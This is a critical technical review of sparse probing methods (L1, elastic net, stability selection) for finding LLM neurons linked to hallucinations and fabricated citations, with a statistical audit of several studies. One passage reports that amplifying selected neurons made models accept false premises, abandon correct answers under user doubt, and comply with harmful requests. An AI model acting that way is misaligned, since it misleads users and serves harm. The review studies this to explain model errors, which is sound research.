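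One encouraging exception came from a well-known data set of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, in which about a quarter of the labels disagreed with the majority vote of three language models. On those sentences, a single SAE feature agreed with the models much more often than logistic regression did, though both classifiers were trained on the original labels. A classifier with only one feature is less able to fit mistakes in its training data.

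Part of the disagreement with more positive studies comes from the choice of baseline. SAE probes that used only the last word of a text beat the baselines on 2.2% of data sets. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%. But the figure fell to 8.7% when Kantamneni and colleagues also let the raw-activation probe learn which words to attend to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, adds that the positive and negative results need not conflict, because the studies also differ in which features they select and which classifiers they use.

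Later work mostly agrees with the negative result. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) found that probes on SAE features and on raw activations had the same average score, 92.21, across eight text-classification tasks. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features are known. Ordinary logistic regression on the activations detected those features with a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88.

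The L1 penalty is still common. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) used it for probes on 1,024 SAE features, hypothesizing that only a few would be relevant to any one concept. Adding an L2 penalty might change which features such a probe selects, but it couldn't recover information that the autoencoder had lost.

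## Hallucination neurons chosen by L1 alone, and an audit of them

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, used a pure L1 probe to look for neurons that predict when a language model will hallucinate, or state something false as though it were true. In six models, they found sets that made up at most 0.035% of the feed-forward units. Since an L1 penalty tends to keep one of several near-copies, these neurons could be arbitrary members of larger groups. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, an audit by Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, tested the method on two small Google models. It shows that the selection isn't unique, but not that the selected neurons and their correlates work together.

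### CETT, a measure of contribution

A neuron in both studies is a feed-forward unit. Such a unit can have a large activation and still matter little if its outgoing weights are small, so Gao and colleagues measured contributions to the layer's output instead. If neuron j has activation aⱼ and outgoing weights vⱼ, the block's output at one token is o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ, and

CETTⱼ = ‖aⱼvⱼ‖ / ‖o‖

These values can sum to more than 1, so they are not shares of a whole. For example, if one neuron pushes the output 3 units in one direction and another pushes it 2 units in the opposite direction, the output has length 1 and the neurons have CETTs of 3 and 2. The measure also ignores the sign of the activation.

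The abbreviation CETT comes from *ReLU² Wins* (2024), where it stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation". It measures the error from dropping many weak neurons at once. Dropping about 70% of them gave a CETT of only 0.2. Gao and colleagues adapted the idea to single neurons.

### The L1 probe

For each TriviaQA question, Gao and colleagues sampled 10 responses. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without refusing. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer. They averaged CETT over those tokens, and separately over the other tokens, to get two training examples per response. They labelled an example y = 1 only if it came from the answer tokens of a false response. The probe minimises the summed logistic loss plus an L1 penalty of strength λ. With about 4,000 examples and hundreds of thousands of neurons,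 the data alone can't determine the weights.

Gao and colleagues chose the λ that maximised the sum of two scores: the probe's accuracy on held-out data and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. The second score favours neurons that the model can do without when answering questions. They then kept only the neurons with positive weights and named them H-Neurons.

Discarding the negative weights could change what the list means. Suppose neuron A is active on every answer and neuron B only on true ones. The probe can detect false answers by subtracting B from A. A then has a positive weight and counts as a hallucination neuron, although its activity alone doesn't distinguish false answers from true ones.

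### Detection

Gao and colleagues tested the probes on single responses to new questions, and compared them with probes on the same number of random neurons. The table gives each probe's accuracy in per cent, with the accuracy of the random-neuron probe in brackets. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column covers questions about things that don't exist.

| model | share selected | TriviaQA | BioASQ | non-existent things |
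|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.035% | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.001% | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.010% | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.018% | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.002% | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001% | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

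The selected neurons did worse than random ones in only one comparison, Llama 3.1 8B on non-existent things. On TriviaQA they did better by 14 to 20 points. This is good evidence that the ranking finds informative neurons, but these set sizes are where selection tends to help most. The advantage can disappear in larger sets. In *NeuroActiSep*, which ranked neurons without an L1 penalty, random sets of several thousand neurons slightly outperformed selected sets of the same size in all three models on the data used for selection.

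### Turning the neurons up and down

To test for a causal effect, Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of all the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3. They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, followed false information in the prompt, abandoned a correct answer when the user doubted it, or complied with a harmful request. These rates generally rose with the factor, though not always steadily. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If those are percentage points per unit, the rates rose by roughly 7 to 9 points on average as the factor went from 0 to 3.

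Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety. That conclusion fits the results and would also fit a list that includes neurons like A, which promote giving any kind of answer. But Gao and colleagues report no such scaling of random neurons, so some of the change could come from disturbing the network. They also didn't scale the neurons one at a time, so the effect could come from the whole set or from a few strong members.

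The four behaviours do not include simply getting an ordinary question wrong. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested this more directly, using L1 probes to select neurons in three models. Setting those neurons to zero changed the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.32), and tripling their activations changed it by −0.06. Their version of CETT leaves out the division by ‖o‖, so they may have selected somewhat different neurons. Still, the result suggests that neurons can help detect errors without having much influence on them.

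### The audit's five checks

Cavus and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Each has 34 layers of 10,240 feed-forward units, or 348,160 candidates. They proposed five checks, each with a rule of thumb for when to worry:

1. Find each selected neuron's highest absolute correlation with any unselected neuron. It is a concern if more than about 30% of the selected neurons have a correlation above 0.7.
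2. Refit the probe on at least five bootstrap samples, which are random draws from the training data with replacement. The mean Jaccard overlap between selections should be at least 0.7.
3. Fit a ridge probe and take equally many of its top neurons. At least half of the L1 selection should be among them.
4. Scale the selected neurons in the running model, and compare the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers.
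5. Repeat the selection on other data sets and models. Overlap near zero suggests that the neurons are specific to one data set or model.

The L1 probe detected hallucinations in both models. In Gemma 3 4B, it reached an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA with nine neurons, 0.974 on BioASQ with eight, and 0.628 with four on NQ-Open, a set of web questions.

Cavus and colleagues say that their results on TriviaQA and BioASQ exceed the original ones, but they compare their AUROC minus 0.5 with a different quantity, Gao and colleagues' lead in accuracy over random neurons. It is fairer to compare the accuracy of probes trained on TriviaQA, averaged over true and false answers. For Gemma 3 4B, this was 71.2% on TriviaQA and 78.1% on BioASQ in the audit, against 76.9% and 71.0% in the original study. The results therefore agree fairly well, even though the audit selected nine neurons and the original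 study about 35.

Unlike the original study, the audit counts refusals as incorrect, so its "hallucinated" class can include responses such as "I don't know." Some of the selected neurons may therefore detect refusals.

### Correlated partners

The results of the first three checks for Gemma 3 4B are below. The TriviaQA column comes from a separate run that selected 10 neurons instead of nine.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
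|---|---|---|---|
| selected neurons | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| with a correlation above 0.7 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| mean Jaccard overlap | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| share also in the top L2 neurons | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 have a strongly correlated partner that the probe left out, as would be expected if the lasso were choosing representatives of correlated groups. The LCA studies lacked this kind of measurement.

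But neurons with a correlation of 0.7 are far from near-copies. In the earlier example of two neurons whose correlations with the target are 0.80 and 0.75, lowering the correlation between them from 0.95 to 0.7 makes the lasso keep both, with weights of 0.48 and 0.31. So at that level, a partner that the lasso leaves out may be less informative. The highest correlations for the audit's neurons ranged from 0.61 to 0.97, so some partners are probably near-copies and others are not. Replacing each selected neuron with its partner and refitting the probe would show which ones are interchangeable.

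The audit also doesn't report how many random neurons would pass the same check. With about 348,000 candidates, many neurons may have at least one partner with a correlation above 0.7. CETT can also create correlations, because it divides the contribution of every neuron in a layer by the same quantity, the length of the layer's output. If the logarithms of two neurons' contributions and of this length are independent and have equal variance, the logarithms of the two CETTs have a correlation of 0.5.

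The disagreement between the L1 and L2 rankings is consistent with the correlations. Ridge (L2) spreads weight over correlated neurons, so a whole group can drop out of the L2 top 10. Differences in scale between neurons could also affect the two rankings, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling.

### Jaccard overlap across resamples

For two selections of the same size, a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 means they share 62% of their neurons, and 0.69 means 82%. Two random sets of 10 neurons from 348,160 would almost never share even one. The probe therefore selects from a small part of the network, but one fit doesn't reliably predict exactly which neurons the next will select. Vaddi and Vaddi found similar instability when they refit probes with five random seeds. Across 60 combinations of model, subject and prompt style, the mean overlap was 0.467, with a range of 0.351 to 0.640.

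Overlap between two fits can be low because near-copies replace one another or because unrelated neurons do. Suppose one fit selects neurons A, B, C and D, and another selects A, B, E and F, where E is a near-copy of C. The Jaccard overlap is 2/6, or 0.33, but it rises to 3/5, or 0.6, if C and E count as one cluster. Counting clusters should make the selections look much more stable when near-copies account for the turnover, but it won't help when unrelated neurons replace one another, and neither should the elastic net's grouping effect. The audit reports correlations and turnover separately, but not whether the neurons that enter are correlated with those that leave.

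The overlap also depends heavily on the penalty and the amount of data. Blicharz and Grunwald measured this for the L1 probes that detect machine-written text from BERT's hidden-state coordinates. These are the results for text from GPT-4, where a smaller C means a stronger penalty:

| C | training pool | mean neurons selected | mean Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 1,000 texts | 9 | 0.433 |
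| 0.005 | 3,500 texts | 51 | 0.617 |
| 0.005 | 7,500 texts | 80 | 0.751 |
| 0.05 | 7,500 texts | 283 | 0.535 |

With 500 texts and C = 0.005, the probe selected no neurons, which counts as a perfect overlap of 1. A fixed threshold such as 0.7 therefore means little without the number of neurons and examples. Blicharz and Grunwald chose C and the sample size partly to maximise overlap, which helps explain why their selections were more stable than the hallucination neurons. They also selected from far fewer candidates (9,216).

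Being stable didn't make the neurons necessary to the full probe. A new probe on the stable neurons alone was 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, but replacing the selected neurons' values with their averages in the full probe's input barely reduced its accuracy for five of the six text generators. For the sixth, Cohere's model, accuracy fell by 1.06 percentage points, compared with 0.06 for random sets of neurons.

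In the grammaticality study described earlier, Wang and colleagues also selected hidden-state coordinates with L1 alone. They adjusted the penalty until the probe kept a target share of the coordinates, from 0.01% to 0.5%, then trained an L2 probe on the coordinates it kept. They did not report whether refits select the same neurons, and they did not ablate the selected set in the running model, so their results are better evidence for an efficient detector than for a localised group of neurons.

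### Different neurons can carry the same signal

In the audit's fifth check, the TriviaQA and BioASQ selections for Gemma 3 4B shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Gemma's TriviaQA selection and MedGemma's BioASQ selection shared three. These overlaps are far larger than drawing neurons at random from the whole network would produce, but any method that finds informative neurons should easily exceed that baseline.

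The probes transferred better than the lists of neurons did. A probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the selections for the two data sets had no neurons in common. This may be the audit's best evidence that the selection isn't unique, because it shows directly that different neurons can detect the same false answers, even if they aren't near-copies of each other.

Transfer was much weaker when the tasks differed more. Vaddi and Vaddi trained L1 probes on six subjects, including law, financial sentiment and flaws in computer code. The mean AUROC was 0.783 on the training subject and 0.563 on the others. They conclude that different kinds of hallucination involve different neurons. However, they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination, even in a two-way classification task. If a model's wrong answers are more often "yes" than "no", a probe can predict errors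 partly by detecting "yes". That signal could reverse on another task, which might explain why some probes did worse than chance on subjects they weren't trained on.

### A small effect in an unexpected direction

For the fourth check, Cavus and colleagues set the selected neurons' activations to zero or doubled them, using 500 questions and five random seeds. The table shows the share of questions that the model answered correctly:

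| | unchanged | set to zero | doubled | random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

On TriviaQA, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, or 12 questions in 500. Suppressing random neurons lowered it by 1.4 points, or seven questions, so the effect specific to the selected neurons is about one point. On BioASQ, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random neurons raised it by 1.8. Since suppressing random neurons can change accuracy this much, it is hard to attribute such small drops to anything special about the selected neurons.

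Cavus and colleagues interpret the results as a statistically significant causal effect beyond the random baseline. But their significance test compares suppression with the unchanged model (p < 0.001 for TriviaQA, p = 0.026 for BioASQ), not with suppression of random neurons. With 500 questions, p-values this low would require nearly every changed answer to go from right to wrong, so the test probably pools the answers from all five seeds. If the seeds reused questions, those answers aren't independent and the p-values are too low.

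Suppressing these neurons lowered the model's accuracy, and so did doubling their activations. If the neurons caused false answers, one might expect suppression to raise accuracy. The simplest explanation is that any change to these neurons slightly damages the model. Another is that suppression makes the model refuse more often, as the over-compliance theory predicts. This would lower accuracy because the audit counts refusals as wrong. Reporting refusals separately from false answers would distinguish the two explanations. Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the intervention harms the model's general abilities.

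### Elastic nets and whole clusters

The audit did not fit an elastic net, so it can't show whether adding an L2 penalty would bring in the missing partners or make the selection more repeatable. A fair test would use the same CETT values and adjust λ₁ so that the L1 and elastic-net probes select the same number of neurons. It would then measure the overlap between refits for both individual neurons and clusters.

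The ablations also left the correlated partners active. If those partners carry the same signal to later layers, they could compensate for the suppressed neurons, as happened in the group of six units that make Llama continue "an" with a vowel. That would explain the small effect, but the effect would also be small if the model didn't use the signal at all.

Ablating whole clusters could separate these explanations. Cavus and colleagues propose a related control for future work, in which the comparison neurons would be highly correlated with the selected ones. A fuller experiment would suppress the selected neurons alone, then their partners alone, then both together, and compare each result with suppressing random clusters of the same size from the same layers. If the partners were compensating, suppressing both together should have a much larger effect than the sum of the separate effects.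 If suppressing whole clusters had no more effect than suppressing random ones, the neurons would still be useful for detecting hallucinations, but there would be little reason to think they help cause them.

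## Neurons linked to fabricated citations, chosen by elastic net

Language models often invent references when a user asks for them. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, used an elastic-net probe to look for the neurons involved. They started from the L1 method of Gao and colleagues, including its CETT measure, and added an L2 term and repeated resampling. This makes the selection more careful than in most earlier work, but they didn't test whether the L2 term changed anything or whether the selected neurons form groups.

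### Labels for five fields

The researchers asked nine models for references on 50 computer science topics, in eight citation styles, with 5, 10 or 15 references per prompt. Each model produced about 240 references per topic, or 12,000 in total. Each reference had five fields: title, authors, venue, year and DOI (an article's permanent identifier). An automatic check compared every field with OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, and GPT-5.4-mini searched the web to settle doubtful cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of a sample of 200 labels.

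The neuron experiments used only Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba and the best of the nine models at this task. When asked for 15 references at once, it got 13% of author lists right, about 40% of titles, years and venues, and 54% of DOIs.

Chen and colleagues first trained ordinary L2 probes on the hidden states to detect errors in each citation field. The probes had AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on their own field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others, which suggests the model has a separate error signal for each field. The separation was weaker in Mistral-Small-24B. Some of the signal may also come from the words themselves. The probe for years worked best at layer 2 of 64, where the model has done little beyond encoding the token, so the probe may partly have learned which years tend to be wrong.

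### An elastic net over 1.77 million neurons

A neuron in this study is a feed-forward unit. The model has 64 layers of 27,648 units, or 1,769,472 candidates. For each reference, Chen and colleagues averaged every neuron's CETT over the tokens of one field, then fitted a separate probe for each field. With λ for the overall strength, each probe minimises

logistic loss + λ Σⱼ [ 0.8|wⱼ| + 0.1wⱼ² ]

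The L1 share is 0.8, so λ₁ = 0.8λ and λ₂ = 0.1λ.

Gradient descent handles the logistic loss and the L2 term. After each step, an operation called soft-thresholding applies the L1 penalty to every weight v, much as in Wong and colleagues' solver:

v → sign(v) · max(|v| − τ, 0)

Here τ is the step size times 0.8λ. The new weight is the value of u that minimises ½(u − v)² + τ|u|, which balances staying near v against having a small absolute value. For positive u, the slope of this cost is u − v + τ. It is zero at u = v − τ, which is positive only if v > τ. Similarly, if v < −τ, the minimum is at u = v + τ. If v is between −τ and τ, the cost rises in both directions from zero, so the new weight is exactly zero. Because weights can be exactly zero, the probe returns a definite list of neurons, unlike an LCA probe.

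The list can still contain neurons that a fully fitted elastic net would leave out. According to *"Active-set complexity" of proximal gradient* (2017), when each step uses all the data, soft-thresholding identifies which of the solution's weights are exactly zero after finitely many steps, under mild conditions. Chen and colleagues instead used stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each slope from a small batch. *A Normal Map-Based Proximal Stochastic Gradient Method* (2023) reports that this gives less sparse solutions, since a noisy slope can push a weight away from zero when the true slope would not. If this happened to one neuron in 1,000 at the last step, it would add about 1,770 neurons to the list.

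Chen and colleagues chose λ by grid search, using a score that rewards validation AUROC and penalises the proportion of neurons with nonzero weights. Going from 100 neurons to 1,000 raises that proportion only from 0.006% to 0.057%, so the score depends almost entirely on AUROC unless the penalty has a very large multiplier. They don't report the multiplier or the λ they chose. They fixed the L1 share at 0.8, and the search didn't favour selecting correlated neurons together.

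### Stability selection

A single fit may select some neurons only because of the particular references in its training data. To remove these, Chen and colleagues used a method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) introduced in *Stability Selection*:

1. Draw half of the examples at random, without replacement.
2. Fit the model and record which features it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
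4. Keep the features whose selection frequency reaches a cut-off, usually between 60% and 90%.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on data about vitamin production in bacteria, with 4,088 genes and 115 samples. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the shuffled genes could only be noise. A lasso tuned by cross-validation selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by selection frequency instead, four of the six unshuffled genes came ahead of all the shuffled ones.

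Chen and colleagues used 20 half-size resamples and kept neurons that were selected in more than 60% of them (at least 13). With so few resamples, the selection frequencies are imprecise. A neuron with a 50% chance of selection in each fit would pass this cut-off 13% of the time, compared with 2% with 100 resamples.

### Interchangeable neurons split the vote

Stability selection can discard a strong signal if several neurons carry it. Suppose two neurons are nearly identical and each lasso fit selects one of them, with equal probability. If the procedure keeps only neurons selected in at least 13 of 20 fits, it has a 74% chance of dropping both.

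Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, studied a simple case in which the target depends on a strong hidden variable and a weaker visible one, and the model is given two slightly noisy copies of the hidden variable. They proved that as the data grow and the copies become more alike, the lasso selects each copy about half the time and the weaker variable almost always. Stability selection then ranks the weaker variable first, even though either copy would predict better. Nouraie, Zhu and Muller (2025), in *A Stable Lasso*, also note that stability selection doesn't fix the lasso's instability with correlated features.

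An L2 term can prevent this by making both copies enter the same fit. Take two neurons that are equally relevant, each with a correlation of 0.775 with the target, and resamples of 100 examples. With squared loss and λ₁ = 0.2, an L1 share of 0.8 corresponds to λ₂ = 0.025. A normal approximation then gives these frequencies:

| correlation between the neurons | lasso selects both | lasso selects a given neuron | elastic net selects both |
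|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 91% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 55% | 78% | 99% |
| 0.999 | 19% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| 0.9999 | 6% | 53% | over 99.9% |

Vote splitting is a problem here only for nearly identical neurons, and even this small L2 term fixes it. The same penalties help less when the neurons aren't equally relevant. In the earlier example of two neurons with a correlation of 0.95, the penalties produce weights of 0.675 and 0.008. If the weaker neuron's correlation with the target fell from 0.75 to 0.74 in a resample, the probe would drop it.

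An L1 share of 0.8 may therefore be enough to keep near-copies together, but this depends on λ and the scale of the CETT values, and Chen and colleagues report neither λ nor any rescaling. A lower share would be safer. In *Balancing the robustness and predictive performance of biomarkers*, Kirk, Witkover and colleagues (2013) tried shares from 0.1 to 1 on simulated data with two groups of relevant variables that had correlations of 0.9. Lower shares gave more stable selections, while higher shares tended to select only one variable from each group.

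Other simulations also suggest that the L2 term helps. In *Stability Selection for Lasso, Ridge and Elastic Net Implemented with AFT Models* (2016), a study of methods for survival data, adding stability selection made the lasso miss more relevant variables and the elastic net miss fewer.

Nouraie, Smith and Muller (2024), in *Bayesian Stability Selection and Inference on Selection Probabilities*, argue that the elastic net doesn't solve the problem of vote splitting between correlated variables. They used an L1 share of 0.2 on 50 examples with 500 variables. Two relevant variables with a correlation of 0.8 were selected 53% and 55% of the time on average, so both missed a 60% cut-off. But a relevant variable that had a larger effect and was uncorrelated with the others was selected only 54% of the time. Too little data therefore seems a better explanation for these low frequencies than vote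 splitting.

Faletto and Bien's solution is to cluster the features and count a vote for a cluster whenever a fit selects any of its members. In the table's example with a correlation of 0.999, the pair would then have a selection frequency of 100%, even under the lasso. This shows the signal is stable, but not that every neuron in the cluster contributes to it.

Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, avoid predefined clusters by comparing the sets of predictions that different features can produce. In their breast cancer example, two two-gene models share no genes, but each gene in one has a correlation of 0.974 or 0.994 with a gene in the other, so the models are nearly the same. Zhang et al. criticise the elastic net for keeping such redundant features, although a researcher looking for correlated groups wants to keep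 them.

### A bound that depends on an unreported number

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also proved a bound on the expected number of false selections, V:

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here q is the average number of features that one fit selects, π is the cut-off and p is the number of candidate features. A false selection is a feature that plays no part in the true model of the labels, so the bound doesn't concern whether a neuron causes errors.

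With π = 0.6 and p = 1,769,472, the bound is q²/353,894, which is below one only if q is less than about 595, or one neuron in 3,000. Chen and colleagues write that the bound is well below one, but they don't report q. For titles, they kept 224 neurons with positive weights, each of which appeared in at least 13 of 20 fits, so these contribute at least 146 to q. The rest comes from neurons with negative weights and from those that missed the cut-off. The bound would be 0.25 if q were 300, 2.8 if it were 1,000, and 11 if it were 2,000. Eleven false selections would matter much more among the 30 neurons they kept for DOIs than among the 224 for titles.

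The bound also has assumptions that neurons are unlikely to meet. The irrelevant features must be exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels wouldn't change the probabilities of selection. This would be true if they were all independent, for example, but some irrelevant neurons resemble informative ones far more than others do. (The selection method must also do no worse than random guessing, which is much easier to satisfy.)

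Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, point out that the original result applies to the average over all possible half-size samples, not to a limited number of random ones. They pair each half-size sample with another drawn from the remaining examples. Their bound doesn't require exchangeability and holds even for a single pair, but it limits the number of rarely selected features rather than the number of false ones. Ten pairs would have taken the same 20 fits that Chen and colleagues ran.

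Chen and colleagues also shuffled the labels and repeated the whole procedure, and no neuron passed the cut-off. This is better evidence against chance selection, but the test may have been too easy to pass. Both it and the original bound treat references as independent, but the model probably cited the same well-known papers in many of the 24 prompts on each topic. Repeated references usually have the same label, so the real data contain fewer independent examples than rows. Shuffling each row separately removes this pattern and makes strong chance correlations less likely. A fairer test would shuffle the labels of distinct papers and resample whole topics.

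### The selected neurons

Like Gao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, for which higher CETT predicts an error. The layers are numbered from 0 to 63:

| field | neurons | layers 0–21 | layers 22–42 | layers 43–63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| title | 224 | 24.6% | 33.9% | 41.5% |
| authors | 78 | 12.8% | 60.3% | 26.9% |
| year | 129 | 16.3% | 37.2% | 46.5% |
| venue | 51 | 49.0% | 19.6% | 31.4% |
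| DOI | 30 | 66.7% | 23.3% | 10.0% |

The different distributions suggest that the sets are not all the same, but the paper doesn't report how many neurons they share, how well the selected neurons detect errors, or how well random sets of the same size would do. In Vankadaru and colleagues' work on medical answers, random sets of a few hundred neurons did about as well as selected ones.

### Suppression and amplification

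To test for causal effects, Chen and colleagues multiplied the activations of one field's neurons by 0, 0.5, 2 or 4 while the model wrote new references. Each condition covered 10 topics and two citation styles, with five references per prompt, for a maximum of 100 references. The table shows the percentage of correct entries in the field that each set was meant to affect:

| field | unchanged | ×0 | ×0.5 | ×2 | ×4 | random neurons ×0 |
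|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| title | 76.3 | 82.8 | 76.5 | 73.2 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| authors | 17.5 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 13.3 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
| year | 48.5 | 46.5 | 44.3 | 40.6 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| venue | 41.2 | 35.1 | 41.1 | 38.9 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI | 54.6 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Suppressing the title neurons raised title accuracy by 6.5 percentage points. With about 100 references per condition, the standard error of this difference is nearly 6 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The same is true of the 6.2-point gain in author accuracy. Accuracy hardly changed for DOIs and fell for years and venues.

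Suppressing the selected neurons compares well with removing random ones mainly because removing the random ones lowered accuracy so much. For titles, that drop accounts for 16.4 points of the 22.9-point difference, which is oddly large for so few neurons. The paper uses one set of random results for all five fields, but the selected sets range from 30 to 224 neurons, so the comparison can't match every set in size. The paper also doesn't describe matching the random neurons by layer.

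Across fields, the test comparing suppression of the selected neurons with suppression of random neurons gave p = 0.062. Chen and colleagues say the result narrowly missed significance because the sample was small, but this test could not have reached significance at the 0.05 level. They excluded venues, where the difference was −0.1 points, and ran a one-sided signed-rank test on the other four fields. With four fields, the lowest possible p-value is 1/16, or 0.0625, which occurs when all four differences are positive, as they were here.

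Amplification had clearer effects. Accuracy in the targeted field fell for all five sets at ×2 and fell further at ×4. This consistency is some evidence that these neurons affect the answers, although every comparison uses the same unamplified baseline, which may have scored well by luck. The larger problem is that Chen and colleagues didn't amplify random neurons for comparison. Multiplying any 224 activations by four might badly disrupt the model.

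### Effects on the other fields

If a set is specific to one field, changing it should mostly affect that field. This table shows changes from the unchanged model in percentage points, with suppression (×0) before the slash and fourfold amplification after it:

| neurons changed | title | authors | year | venue | DOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| title | +6.5 / −71.6 | +2.7 / −17.5 | +6.0 / −37.9 | +0.2 / −33.0 | +1.0 / −52.2 |
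| authors | −7.2 / −6.1 | +6.2 / −9.0 | −3.1 / −15.5 | +2.1 / −16.7 | +4.2 / −13.1 |
| year | +1.5 / −12.5 | +5.7 / −5.8 | −2.0 / −20.8 | +3.2 / −11.4 | +5.0 / +8.2 |
| venue | −3.1 / −8.9 | +3.1 / −5.9 | −8.3 / −10.6 | −6.1 / −9.6 | −2.0 / −20.9 |
| DOI | +0.8 / +4.1 | +1.3 / +6.2 | −5.8 / +9.2 | −0.6 / +11.4 | +0.6 / −16.5 |

Amplifying the title neurons ruined every field. The output was still nearly always valid JSON, the structured format that Chen and colleagues required, but that shows only that the model could follow a template. Some of the damage may come from the wrong titles, because if the model writes the title first, an invented title leaves it with no real authors, year or DOI to recall.

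The other sets give mixed results. Suppressing the year neurons raised accuracy in every field except year. Amplifying the authors neurons lowered the accuracy of years, venues and DOIs by more points than that of authors, though authors accuracy was lower to begin with and could not fall as far. The DOI neurons give the best evidence of a field-specific effect, since amplifying them lowered DOI accuracy by 16.5 points while the other four fields improved. But the same intervention raised authors accuracy by 6.2 points, the same gain as suppressing the authors neurons, so a gain of that size is weak evidence that the authors neurons cause errors in author lists.

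### Do the selected neurons form groups?

The strongest evidence that these sets are coherent groups is the effect of amplifying their neurons together. But Chen and colleagues changed only whole sets, so a few neurons in each could be responsible for the effect. They also didn't look for a shared function. A set could mix neurons for obscure topics, unusual names and uncertainty, since all of these might predict an error.

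Chen and colleagues justify the L2 term by saying that neighbouring neurons have correlated CETT values and that the term encourages the probe to select them together. But the order of feed-forward neurons within a layer is arbitrary, since renumbering them wouldn't change the network. Neither the main text nor the appendices report correlations within the selected sets or compare the results with an L1-only probe. For L1 probes, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* measured correlations and found that most selected neurons had a correlated partner outside the selection. Chen and colleagues give no similar figure to show whether the elastic net selected such partners.

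The 60% cut-off shows that the probe selects each neuron fairly consistently, but not that it selects the neurons together. Two neurons that each appear in 13 of 20 fits could appear together in as few as six, and three such neurons might never all appear in the same fit. Meinshausen and Bühlmann define selection frequencies for sets as well as for single features, so Chen and colleagues could use their existing 20 fits to calculate how often correlated neurons appeared together. Rerunning the probe with only the L1 penalty, while selecting the same number of neurons, would show how much of that joint selection comes from the L2 term.
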